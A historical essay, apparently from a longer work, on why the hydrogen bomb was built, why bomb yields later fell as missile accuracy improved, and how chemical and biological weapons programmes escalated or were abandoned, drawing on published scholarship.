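The armed forces had not asked for a hydrogen bomb before the Soviet test. In mid-November the Pentagon official who dealt with the commission admitted that military analysts had still not thought deeply about how to use one. He added that the existence of a weapon always led to new ideas for its use. The prospect of a hydrogen bomb seems to have created some of the demand for it.

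### Could atomic bombs do the job?

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether it should start an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met at the end of October, and none of the eight members present endorsed one. They still recommended studying how to produce more bomb material, developing atomic bombs for battlefield use, and continuing work on the "booster", an atomic bomb strengthened by a small amount of fusion fuel.

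They put the Super's chance of success within five years at better than even. York stresses this estimate because critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support his moral objections.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Because its power had no inherent limit, they thought it might become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped that an American refusal would set an example and help limit war. Even if the Soviet Union still built a Super and used it, they thought "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective".

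Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion, which condemned the weapon in stronger moral language as "an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the United States to combine its refusal to build the weapon with an invitation to other countries to pledge the same. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and they thought that other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. They too believed that atomic bombs would be an adequate response to a country that broke the pledge.

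The claim that atomic bombs were enough implies that they could substitute for the hydrogen bomb, or Super, and DuBridge tried to quantify this. Because the area destroyed grows more slowly than the yield, he thought that thirty atomic bombs could do the same job as one Super against any realistic target. If a Super cost as much as eight atomic bombs, it would have a nearly fourfold cost advantage for the same damage. The additional time and effort it required reduced this advantage to a factor of two or three. On these estimates, the Super offered a real saving but did not provide a different kind of military power.

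McMahon attacked the moral distinction between the Super and atomic bombs by asking how one Super that scorched a thousand square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the atomic bomb but calls the Super uniquely wicked. It also partly concedes that the Super was militarily unnecessary, because a country with 143 atomic bombs to spare could do the same damage without one. The Super's remaining advantage would be that one plane might get through where 143 might not.

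The strength of the substitution argument therefore depended on how many atomic bombs the United States had and could deliver, which most people in the debate did not know. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books (1982) that George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, never learned the size of the stockpile.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb worried mostly about the Soviet Union having one when the United States did not. Teller wrote that the American situation would then be "hopeless". The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the prospect "intolerable", and said the bomb would deter war and make better use of uranium ore. Commissioner Gordon Dean thought Soviet leaders might hesitate to attack if they knew a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow. Strauss doubted that moral reasons would stop "a government of atheists" from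 building the weapon.

Neither side answered the other's best point. The supporters did not explain why a country with a large stock of atomic bombs would be helpless against a few bigger ones. The committee's majority gave no solid reason to expect Stalin to follow an American example. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Galison and Bernstein add that the committee was divided on the central question of whether the United States would be safe without the Super if the Soviet Union built one. The majority implied that it would be, while Fermi and Rabi made their restraint conditional, which suggests they were less sure.

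The commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. Truman then appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense to advise him, and in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead. According to an account that Bundy traces to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When everyone nodded, he said "we have no choice". He did not wait for evidence that they were actually building one. But members of Congress were also pressing him hard, and he wanted to decide before a public debate could force his decision.

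### From Truman's decision to a working bomb

The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had been spying for the Soviet Union. In March, Truman secretly ordered preparations for mass production of the hydrogen bomb, before anyone knew how to make one. During 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann showed that the existing design would not work, although a 1946 conference at Los Alamos had judged it likely to succeed.

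Ulam found a workable approach to the hydrogen bomb in January 1951, and Teller soon improved on it. They proposed using the energy of an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel, whereas earlier designs had relied on heating it. According to Goncharov, Ulam had been looking for a way to make a more powerful atomic bomb. Research on the atomic bomb therefore led to this solution, and the bomb itself provided the energy to ignite the fusion fuel.

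The new idea also ended much of the opposition. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet", and said that when scientists see something like that, they go ahead and do it, and argue afterwards about what to do with it. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had refused to join the project in 1949 and had hoped it would prove impossible, now worked on it.

| Date | Country | Yield | Kind of device |
|---|---|---|---|
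| November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | First large fusion explosion, too cumbersome to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb with no fusion fuel |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | 400 kilotons | Partly fusion, small enough to drop from a plane |
| March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | Fusion device that could readily become a bomb |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | A few megatons | First Soviet bomb comparable in principle to the American design |

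Whether the United States or the Soviet Union built the first hydrogen bomb depends partly on what counts as one. American experts usually say that the Soviet device of 1953 was not a "true" hydrogen bomb. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) attributes this partly to national pride. The device was a usable weapon with about 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. But *The Soviet Response* explains that its design limited how much fusion fuel it could hold, so it could not be scaled up indefinitely. It was also no more powerful than the largest American atomic bomb, even though yield was where hydrogen bombs most clearly surpassed atomic bombs.

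Galison and Bernstein reject the familiar story of two fixed camps, one led by Teller and the other by Oppenheimer, because the scientists changed their minds. Of the main figures, only Teller was consistent. Oppenheimer supported the Super during the war, opposed it after Hiroshima, accepted it in 1947, opposed it again in October 1949 and supported it after the 1951 idea. Nine days before he joined in the committee's 1949 report, he had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon".

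Most of these changes followed political events, such as Hiroshima, the failure of the talks on control and the Soviet test. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, led some reluctant scientists to join the project. Scientific curiosity alone cannot explain when physicists supported the project, because they had the basic idea by 1942. Curiosity mattered much more after 1951, when they had a design that seemed likely to work.

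### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

In October 1949, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. Evidence from the Soviet side makes it very doubtful that the Soviet Union would have held back.

The Soviet Union had been interested in fusion weapons for more than four years when Truman made his decision on the hydrogen bomb. In September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off fusion. Frenkel did not know that Kurchatov already had intelligence reports about similar American work. In December Soviet physicists presented a study of the subject to the project's technical council, which ordered only some measurements. A small theoretical group began work in June 1946, as Goncharov recounts.

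The Soviet government set up a large, high-priority hydrogen bomb programme after its own atomic bomb worked in August 1949, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). Bundy found no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated, and thought they had decided at about the same time as Truman or even earlier. If so, they were not waiting to see what he would do.

Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb was partly a reaction to American research and to American nuclear weapons in general. In October 1945 a British newspaper reported a physicist's claim that scientists could now make a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan. Soviet officials were concerned enough to send someone to ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr whether this was true, and Bohr doubted it. Spies continued to send reports on American fusion work in 1946 and 1947. If Truman had refused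 to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950, it would have been too late to prevent the Soviet reaction.

York, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, asked what the United States would have lost by refusing to develop the hydrogen bomb. He did not assume that the Soviet Union would hold back too, so the evidence of early Soviet work does not refute his argument. In his two main alternatives, the United States improves its atomic bombs, continues work on the booster, and starts a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet test of August 1953. The alternatives differ in how soon the Soviet Union builds a bomb of several megatons.

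| | First American bomb of several megatons | First Soviet bomb of several megatons |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

York thought the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have taken longer without the American test of 1952. That test proved that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues about how the device worked. In the worst case, he thought, the two countries would have finished within months of each other. He argued that this would hardly have mattered, because producing many bombs from a prototype takes years and the United States had the greater production capacity. The United States would also have had its large stock of atomic bombs and the 500-kiloton design.

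York's least certain assumption is that the Americans would have found the right design on time. They found it in 1951 while preparing for a test prompted by the first Soviet atomic bomb, and without that test they might have found it later. York replies that by 1953 they would have had much faster computers and results from the booster test, which they had planned before the Soviet explosion. He may also have overestimated how much Soviet scientists depended on American clues. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) attributes many of the important early Soviet ideas to independent work, although espionage helped. That independence makes York's worst case more likely, but not the disaster that Strauss expected.

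The political consequences of refusing to develop the hydrogen bomb are harder to judge. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that any president who refused would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough. He may be right, though the public was less eager for the weapon than Congress was. In a March 1950 poll, 68 percent of Americans favoured seeking international control before going ahead with the bomb, even though most expected the attempt to fail.

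Seeking a bargain with the Soviet Union was a different option from refusing alone to build the hydrogen bomb. Bundy's main regret was that nobody had developed the Fermi and Rabi proposal into a ban on testing fusion weapons, which each country could have monitored from outside the other's borders and which would have allowed theoretical work to continue. Truman received hints of this approach. The commissioners' memorandum described the conditional pledge, and even Dean and Strauss suggested trying secret talks with the Soviet Union first. But neither government raised the matter with the other. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and the early Soviet programme is a reason to doubt it. The programme shows that Soviet leaders wanted the weapon when they expected the Americans to have it too, but they might still have accepted a ban in exchange for American restraint.

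In both of York's cases, the world's first explosion of several megatons happens about three years later than it actually did. York also saw a small chance of a much better outcome, in which nobody found the design until President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, and the two leaders might have managed to control the weapon. Truman's decision probably brought the hydrogen bomb forward, but it is much less likely to have determined whether anyone ever built one.

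### Separating the causes

The technical link between the two bombs is the best-supported part of the case. Without an atomic bomb, nobody had a practical way to ignite the fusion fuel in a hydrogen bomb. The atomic bomb programme also supplied reactors, designers and the research that led Stanislaw Ulam to his idea for compressing that fuel.

Rivalry mainly explains the timing of American work on the hydrogen bomb. That work was slow for four years after the United States had a working atomic bomb to use as a trigger, and it sped up within weeks of the Soviet atomic test. Once both states had the atomic bomb, American officials looked for a new advantage in the hydrogen bomb, as in the extension of Koubi's model to a second race. Technical readiness and rivalry are harder to separate in the Soviet Union, because the success of its own atomic bomb freed people to work on the hydrogen bomb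 while the American threat gave them a reason to do so.

Knowing that a hydrogen bomb could work may also have helped the Soviet Union after 1952, though York could only infer this. Laboratories and officials left over from the Manhattan Project clearly made a rapid American programme possible, but they had also been there during the slow years, so they cannot by themselves explain why the work suddenly sped up.

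The atomic bomb also delayed the hydrogen bomb while the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Work on the two bombs competed for tritium and staff, the atomic bomb gave the committee a reason to think that a bigger bomb was unnecessary, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned several of the best physicists against the hydrogen bomb. These effects were too weak to stop the hydrogen bomb's development once the monopoly had ended.

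Scientific progress explains well where the idea for the hydrogen bomb came from. By the early 1940s physicists understood both fission and the fusion that powers the stars, and anyone who knew about both could think of using fission to start fusion. Hagiwara and Fermi thought of it before there was an atomic bomb, and Frenkel did so without knowing about the American work. Shared knowledge also helps explain why two rival countries reached similar results within a few years, although spying and fear of each other make it impossible to say how much.

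The Cold War cannot have been the common cause of both American weapons, since the United States began the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany. It is more plausibly the common cause of the two Soviet ones. If the Manhattan Project had failed, other countries could still have used the same physics, and one of them would probably have built an atomic bomb later. The hydrogen bomb could not have been built until after that.

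## Why did nuclear bombs stop getting bigger?

One hydrogen bomb can ignite a larger one, so in principle designers could have kept building bigger bombs without limit. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union had well-funded laboratories, a bitter rivalry and recent proof that the method worked, so most of the mechanisms that could lead from one weapon to a worse one were present. Yet no one has exploded a larger bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and by then the average American nuclear weapon was already shrinking.

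### Plans for a gigaton bomb

In July 1954, four months after the American 15-megaton test, Edward Teller told the General Advisory Committee about designs for two much larger bombs. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and would trigger Sundial, which would yield 10,000. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) cites a 1963 study suggesting that a 10,000-megaton explosion 28 miles up could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, about the size of France.

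Most of Teller's testimony is still secret, but *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the minutes of the committee's response. One member was shocked and thought the bomb "would contaminate the earth". Isidor Rabi, who had condemned the hydrogen bomb in 1949, called the talk an "advertising stunt". He underestimated Teller's laboratory at Livermore in California, which worked on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never took place.

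At the same meeting Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the United States had little use for anything bigger. He thought that if it could routinely make 3-megaton warheads that were easy to deliver, new designs should be smaller weapons for the battlefield. This is a clear example of saturation, although Bradbury also ran the laboratory that had made the successful large bombs, while Livermore's only hydrogen bomb so far had failed.

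Some of the armed forces disagreed with him. In 1957 Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority, partly to break open bunkers inside mountains. A study for President Eisenhower advised against it, largely because it would bring bad publicity. In 1958 the head of the Air Force asked about bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons. His staff concluded that a 1,000-megaton weapon might be feasible but was undesirable, because its lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders and testing it might be impractical. The largest bomb the United States ever fielded was the Mark 41, which yielded about 25 megatons.

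### The Soviet superbombs

Late in 1955 Avraami Zavenyagin, a minister in the Soviet nuclear programme, proposed enlarging the new Soviet hydrogen bomb by adding much more fuel. Engineers designed the larger bomb, RDS-202, to yield 20 to 30 megatons. It weighed about 25 tons, and workers had to weld the front of its casing together from 1,520 pieces. It was ready by the autumn of 1956, but scientists could not reliably predict how far the blast and fallout would travel, and officials postponed the test. Zavenyagin died on the last day of that year. The government put the bomb into storage in 1957 and decided a year later to dismantle it, keeping only the casing.

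In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he would end the pause in nuclear testing that the Soviet Union and the United States had observed since 1958. He wanted to look strong during a crisis over Berlin, and he had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States. Someone at the meeting seems to have suggested a 100-megaton bomb, and Khrushchev seized on the idea.

According to later Russian accounts, the scientists already had a larger bomb in mind. They had read speculation about gigaton bombs in the foreign press and tried to work out whether such bombs were plausible. The abandoned RDS-202 bomb also helped them build a larger one. They had come across its old casing, and the casing's size inspired them to attempt a full-scale test. Newer design methods let them plan for at least three times the yield of RDS-202 in a casing of the same size.

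Andrei Sakharov, who managed the project, halved the yield for the test by replacing uranium in the bomb with lead. On 30 October 1961 a plane dropped the bomb, later known as the Tsar Bomba (emperor bomb), over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. It exploded with the force of 50 megatons, more than 3,300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Sakharov hoped that setting an absolute record would make this the last series of tests in the atmosphere, but the Soviet Union went on testing large bombs for another year.

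### Secret American interest

The White House dismissed the Soviet test as a political act and said that such large bombs "would not provide an essential military capability". In private, American officials were studying how to build one. Twelve days before the explosion, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had told President Kennedy that the United States could make a 100-megaton bomb weighing about 30,000 pounds, and that a crash effort might produce one within a year. In March 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, set a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that designers could develop without further tests and a B-52 could carry. Later that year, while defending a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, he assured Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in such bombs.

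The Soviet bomb had therefore revived American interest, much as Koubi's model would predict for a state that sees a rival's breakthrough. But officials struggled to say what they would do with an equivalent bomb. A scientist at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, noted in 1962 that the military would like to have a few "even though no known targets justify such weapons".

Sandia still prepared for tests in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. *The possibility of bigger bangs* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes one of its test casings, which was so large that a B-52 could carry it only with the bomb bay doors removed. By early 1964, an official who reviewed the plans was not persuaded by the case for using such a bomb as a weapon, but he justified a possible test as a way to learn what such a bomb would do to the United States. The idea faded, and in 1976 Sandia gave NASA the vehicle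 it had built to move one of the giant casings.

### What happened to the stockpile

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives yearly totals from which the average yield of an American weapon can be calculated up to 1961.

| Year | Weapons | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 kilotons |
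| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 200 kilotons |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.2 megatons |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.1 megatons |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 490 kilotons |

The average yield rose 160-fold in twelve years, then fell by almost two-thirds in three. At first it fell because the United States was adding thousands of smaller weapons, while total megatonnage was still rising. In 1961 the country also retired many of its largest bombs. The total dropped by 9,543 megatons that year with the retirement of 1,571 weapons, so those weapons must have averaged at least six megatons each. The total recovered to nearly 17,000 megatons in 1964, then declined almost every year, to 2,375 in 1994.

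Average yield peaked four years before the Tsar Bomba and six years before the test ban treaty, so neither can have started the decline. The treaty did make it much harder to return to very large bombs, because nobody could contain a 50-megaton explosion underground.

### Ten bombs or one

Blast radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, Y, because the energy spreads up into the sky and down into the earth as well as across a city. The area destroyed therefore grows as

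A ∝ Y^(2/3)

If n equal bombs have the same total yield as one large bomb, each covers n^(−2/3) times the large bomb's area. Together they cover n × n^(−2/3), or n^(1/3), times that area, provided that their areas do not overlap. Ten 1-megaton bombs therefore cover about 2.15 times the area of one 10-megaton bomb.

Several smaller bombs can damage more area than one large bomb with the same total yield. In Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb covers about 1,300 square miles, but ten of the smaller ones would cover about 2,800. One megaton is already enough to destroy most cities, so much of the area around a single giant explosion might be farmland or sea. The difference is smaller for fire damage, because the area a bomb can set on fire grows faster with yield than the area it can blow down.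 At yields like Sundial's, the ordinary scaling rules stop working because the explosion in effect blows a hole in the atmosphere.

A large bomb is also hard to carry, because weight grows roughly in proportion to yield. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) compares weapons by explosive energy per unit of weight. The Hiroshima bomb produced 0.003 kilotons per kilogram. The weapon designer Ted Taylor put the best ratio achieved at about 6, probably close to the practical limit. At that ratio, Gnomon would have weighed at least 167 tonnes, about eight times what a B-52 could carry, and Sundial about 1,700 tonnes.

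By contrast, the W76, a later warhead for submarine missiles, weighs 164 kilograms and yields 100 kilotons. Every American design that yields a few hundred kilotons and weighs less than a tonne dates from after 1962. Designers were still improving their weapons, but they used the improvements to make warheads lighter.

American leaders gave up on very large bombs at a time when their scientists expected to be able to make much more efficient ones. After its 1962 tests, the United States thought it might fit 50 megatons into a 4,500-kilogram package, or 11 kilotons per kilogram. This suggests that weapons can stop growing before they reach the limits of physics or engineering.

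### How accuracy replaced yield

A silo, the underground concrete shelter that protects a missile, can survive a nuclear explosion that would flatten a city, unless the explosion is very close. Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half of its warheads would land. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives a simple measure of how dangerous a warhead is to a silo:

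k = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Halving the CEP makes k four times as large. A designer would need eight times the yield to get the same increase, because 8^(2/3) is 4.

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) estimated that a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of an American silo to destroy the missile inside. The best Soviet missiles had a CEP of about 250 metres and carried 550-kiloton warheads, so each warhead had a 63 percent chance of destroying its target if everything worked. The other rows in the table extend this example with the standard formula P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²), where R is the 300-metre radius.

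| CEP | Chance that 550 kilotons destroys the silo | Yield needed for a 63 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | 6 percent | 35 megatons |
| 500 metres | 22 percent | 4.4 megatons |
| 250 metres | 63 percent | 550 kilotons |
| 125 metres | 98 percent | 69 kilotons |

If half the warheads aimed at a target landed more than a kilometre away (a CEP of one kilometre), even the Mark 41 would have been too small. Large warheads had made up for poor aim, and better guidance removed much of the need for them. The Soviet Union, whose missiles were less accurate for much of the Cold War, kept bigger warheads for longer, including one of about 25 megatons on a version of its SS-18 missile. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) notes that total Soviet megatonnage remained well above the American figure in the later Cold War. Soviet rockets were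 also very large, though, which made heavy warheads easier to carry.

The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* attributes the 75 percent fall in American megatonnage between 1960 and 1983 more to military reasons such as accuracy than to arms control. That is plausible for the long decline after 1964, but accuracy explains the drop in average yield between 1957 and 1961 less well, because missiles were still inaccurate then and bombers carried most of the weapons. The influx of small battlefield weapons and the advantages of lighter bombs better explain the early fall.

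Accuracy did not help with every target. In the 1960s the Defense Department still believed that very large bombs were much better at destroying deep bunkers. But a bomb that digs into the ground before exploding passes far more of its energy to the rock. Physics Today's *Nuclear Bunker Busters, Mini-Nukes, and the US Nuclear Stockpile* calculates that a 10-kiloton bomb exploding two metres down does as much underground damage as a 200-kiloton bomb at the surface.

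### Fallout and radiological weapons

Radioactive fallout made very large bombs less attractive because their users could not control where it went. The 15-megaton test in 1954 forced the evacuation of inhabited atolls. Sakharov calculated in 1958 that even a "clean" bomb, with little fission, would cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton around the world over 8,000 years, by making carbon in the air radioactive. The Tsar Bomba was one of the cleanest bombs ever tested for its size, because Sakharov replaced uranium with lead so that only 3 percent of the yield came from fission. On his estimate, the test would still eventually kill about 330,000 people.

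A designer could also choose materials that would make a bomb's fallout more radioactive. In February 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned in an American radio discussion of a hydrogen bomb that could poison the whole world. In the best-known version, the cobalt bomb, neutrons from the explosion would turn a cobalt casing into cobalt-60, which emits penetrating gamma rays and takes about five years to lose half its radioactivity. A few weeks in a shelter would not be enough to protect survivors. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) and the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the idea famous, but there is no good evidence that any state ever built a cobalt bomb.

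States have tested simpler radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The US Army tested munitions containing radioactive tantalum in Utah between 1949 and 1952, and Iraq tested a few radiological bombs in 1987. Neither country fielded them. Material radioactive enough to harm people quickly is dangerous to handle and soon decays in storage, while the same amount of a longer-lived material gives off radiation more slowly. Armies that already had nuclear weapons could produce plenty of fallout by exploding them near the ground. A cobalt bomb would be even less useful in a war, because the wind could carry its radioactive dust back to the country that used it, so its only plausible use is as a threat.

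### Did destructiveness only change form?

Someone who believes that weapons will always keep getting more destructive can reply that states found other ways to increase their destructive power. Wellerstein points out that the United States built a gigaton arsenal without ever building a gigaton bomb. In 1960 that arsenal totaled 20,491 megatons, about the same as two Sundials, and was far easier to deliver.

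The scaling rule gives a rough test of this objection. If every weapon in the stockpile had the average yield for its year, then in 1957 the stockpile could have destroyed about 11,900 times the area that one megaton destroys. The figure rises to about 19,900 in 1960 and falls to 13,900 in 1961. These are somewhat overestimated, because the real weapons varied in size. The objection is therefore right for the first few years, when individual weapons shrank but the arsenal as a whole could destroy a larger area.

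The National Academy of Sciences put the average American yield at just above 200 kilotons in 1997. If we use 200 kilotons for 1994, that year's stockpile could have destroyed an area of about 4,100 units, roughly a fifth of the 1960 figure. Megatonnage fell further, by almost 90 percent, but the drop in area is far too large for the arsenal to have only changed form in those decades.

From the late 1960s, a single missile could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, so one attacking missile might destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, each with several warheads of its own. Simple calculations suggested that 2,000 Soviet warheads could destroy nearly 90 percent of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. Bunn and Tsipis thought this was exaggerated, partly because some missiles fail and one explosion can wreck the next warhead to arrive. They concluded that Soviet leaders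 could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half. Defenders could also strengthen their silos with more concrete. In Leitenberg's figures, increasing a silo's resistance from 300 to 2,000 pounds per square inch cut an American warhead's chance of destroying it from 97 to 59 percent.

Since then the attacker's position has improved. Lieber and Press (2016) argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that accurate weapons, better sensors and smaller arsenals have made it much more feasible to disarm a nuclear rival. Postol (2017) estimated in *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* that a new fuse had raised the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hardened targets from about 20 percent to 100 percent. The fuse makes a warhead more likely to explode close enough to its target to destroy it. Conventional explosives may now be enough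 to destroy some hardened targets. Snyder (2024) found in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* that precise conventional cruise missiles would typically have a better than 90 percent chance of destroying a silo.

Whether these are successor weapons depends on the measure. They are much better at destroying silos, but each one destroys a smaller area, and Lieber and Press think some attacks could now cause almost no fallout and far fewer deaths. This could also make nuclear war more likely if a leader believed a first strike would work. That would be a serious danger, but a different one from the danger Einstein saw in the hydrogen bomb.

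### The latest nuclear weapons

New American weapons still fit this pattern. The New York Sun's *America Moves Up Construction of Nuclear Bomb 24 Times More Powerful* (2025) describes a decision to speed up production of the B61-13, whose yield of about 360 kilotons is 24 times that of the Hiroshima bomb but roughly one-seventieth that of the Mark 41. The United States continues to fund its nuclear forces. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Congressional Budget Office expects them to cost $946 billion through 2034, and essentially all the missiles, submarines and bombers will need refurbishing or replacing over the next two decades.

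China has been expanding its nuclear arsenal mainly by adding warheads. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected it to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China still has some missiles with warheads of several megatons.

The most likely exception is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that President Putin said his country had tested in October 2025. Its yield is secret, but some analysts have speculated that it could carry a very large warhead. If so, the torpedo would avoid some of the problems that made the Tsar Bomba impractical. It would not have to fit into a plane, and its purpose would be to threaten coastal cities even if the United States could shoot down missiles. Wellerstein warns that a very large explosion at sea level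 could spread deadly contamination over hundreds of thousands of square miles.

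## Have chemical and biological weapons followed the same pattern?

During the First World War, armies went from one poison gas to a worse one in little more than two years, although the gases had no technical link like the one between the atomic and hydrogen bombs. Chemists had known the main gases since the nineteenth century or earlier, and an army could make any of them without having made the others.

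### Gas and masks

On 22 April 1915 German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium and broke a long stretch of the Allied line. German commanders wanted to end the trench stalemate and were short of explosive shells. An 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, but German officials argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Allied soldiers soon had crude masks, and each side then looked for gases that the other side's masks could not stop.

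| Date | German step | Allied reply |
|---|---|---|
| April 1915 | Chlorine | Simple masks, then British chlorine in September |
| December 1915 | Phosgene, which was deadlier and harder to filter | Better masks, and French phosgene shells early in 1916 |
| July 1917 | Mustard gas, which injured the skin as well as the lungs | French mustard gas in June 1918 and British in September |

Masks probably drove this escalation as much as enemy gas did. They had made chlorine much less effective, so Germany would have had a reason to replace it even if the Allies had never used gas. Better defences also led to better attacks in the later race between missiles and silos.

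Germany led in gas warfare largely because it had the world's largest dye industry, which already handled many of the necessary chemicals. The Allies took about a year to produce their own mustard gas. The first gas attack gave both sides a motive to develop chemical weapons and led them to set up special units and laboratories, but it did not lead to the discovery of the later gases.

The later gases were also worse only in some ways. By common estimates, gas injured or killed about 1.3 million people in the war, of whom about 90,000 died. Mustard gas killed only a few percent of its victims. It did not kill a larger share of them than chlorine did, but it was worse in that it could disable soldiers even if they wore masks.

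### Nerve agents and insecticides

Nerve agents are far more toxic than any gas used in the First World War, and they came from research on pest control. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German firm IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides. One of his compounds killed insects very well but was too dangerous for farmers to use. The company told the army about it because a 1935 decree required German firms to report inventions with a possible military use. Schrader found a more toxic compound in 1938. By the end of the Second World War, Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of the first compound.

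The older gases contributed little or nothing to Schrader's discovery. Two chemists in Berlin had described the poisonous effects of related compounds in a 1932 paper, so somebody else would probably have reached the same result before long. But the gas war of 1915 to 1918 had left Germany with military chemists who knew how to turn a new poison into a weapon, and without them Schrader's compound might have remained a failed insecticide.

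In the early 1950s, chemists at the British firm ICI, also working on insecticides, found an even more toxic group of compounds. By then the British government had studied the German nerve agents and was asking firms to report unusually poisonous substances. Its weapons scientists recognised the military value of the discovery and shared it with the United States, which later mass-produced a nerve agent of this type, VX. The discoveries in both Germany and Britain came from civilian research, but Britain's knowledge of the German agents made it easier to recognise that the new compounds could be made into a more destructive weapon.

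Germany never used its nerve agents in battle. In May 1943, a few months after the defeat at Stalingrad, Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a director of IG Farben, about them. Ambros reportedly answered that the Allies could make more poison gas than Germany, and that they probably knew about nerve agents too, because the basic research was in print. In fact, the Allies learned of nerve agents only when they captured German shells in April 1945.

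Poor Toulabi (2021) argues in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* that the threat of retaliation in kind was an important reason why the main powers did not use chemical weapons against each other in the Second World War. This fits Germany well, since Allied bombers could reach its cities and Churchill had publicly threatened to use gas if Germany did. Hitler had been gassed as a soldier in 1918, but personal revulsion is a weaker explanation because his regime murdered people in gas chambers.

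Germany's mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents encouraged restraint, unlike the American mistake about the missile gap. Fear of retaliation kept Germany from using nerve agents, but Schrader still discovered them and the army still stockpiled them.

### A ban and a secret expansion

In the Soviet Union, the chemical weapons programme led directly to a biological one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the biological programme to the Military Chemical Agency, which the Red Army set up in 1925 after Russian troops had suffered from German gas. One of the first acts of its director, Yakov Fishman, was to open a small biological laboratory. In 1928 he reported that biological warfare was feasible, and a secret decree put his agency in charge of preparing for it. But the typhus epidemic of 1918 to 1922 could have given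 Soviet leaders the idea even without gas. There were 20 to 30 million cases in Soviet territory, and about a tenth of the patients died.

The United States also built a large programme, with about 3,400 staff during the Cold War. President Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969, after what NTI's *United States Biological Overview* describes as an extensive policy review. Poor Toulabi gives several reasons, including public opinion and the prospect of an international ban. The United States had also decided that its nuclear weapons were enough to deter a major attack, including a biological one. This is a clear case of substitution. Tests had shown that biological weapons could kill people over large areas, but the United States gave them up because it could threaten the same harm with nuclear weapons.

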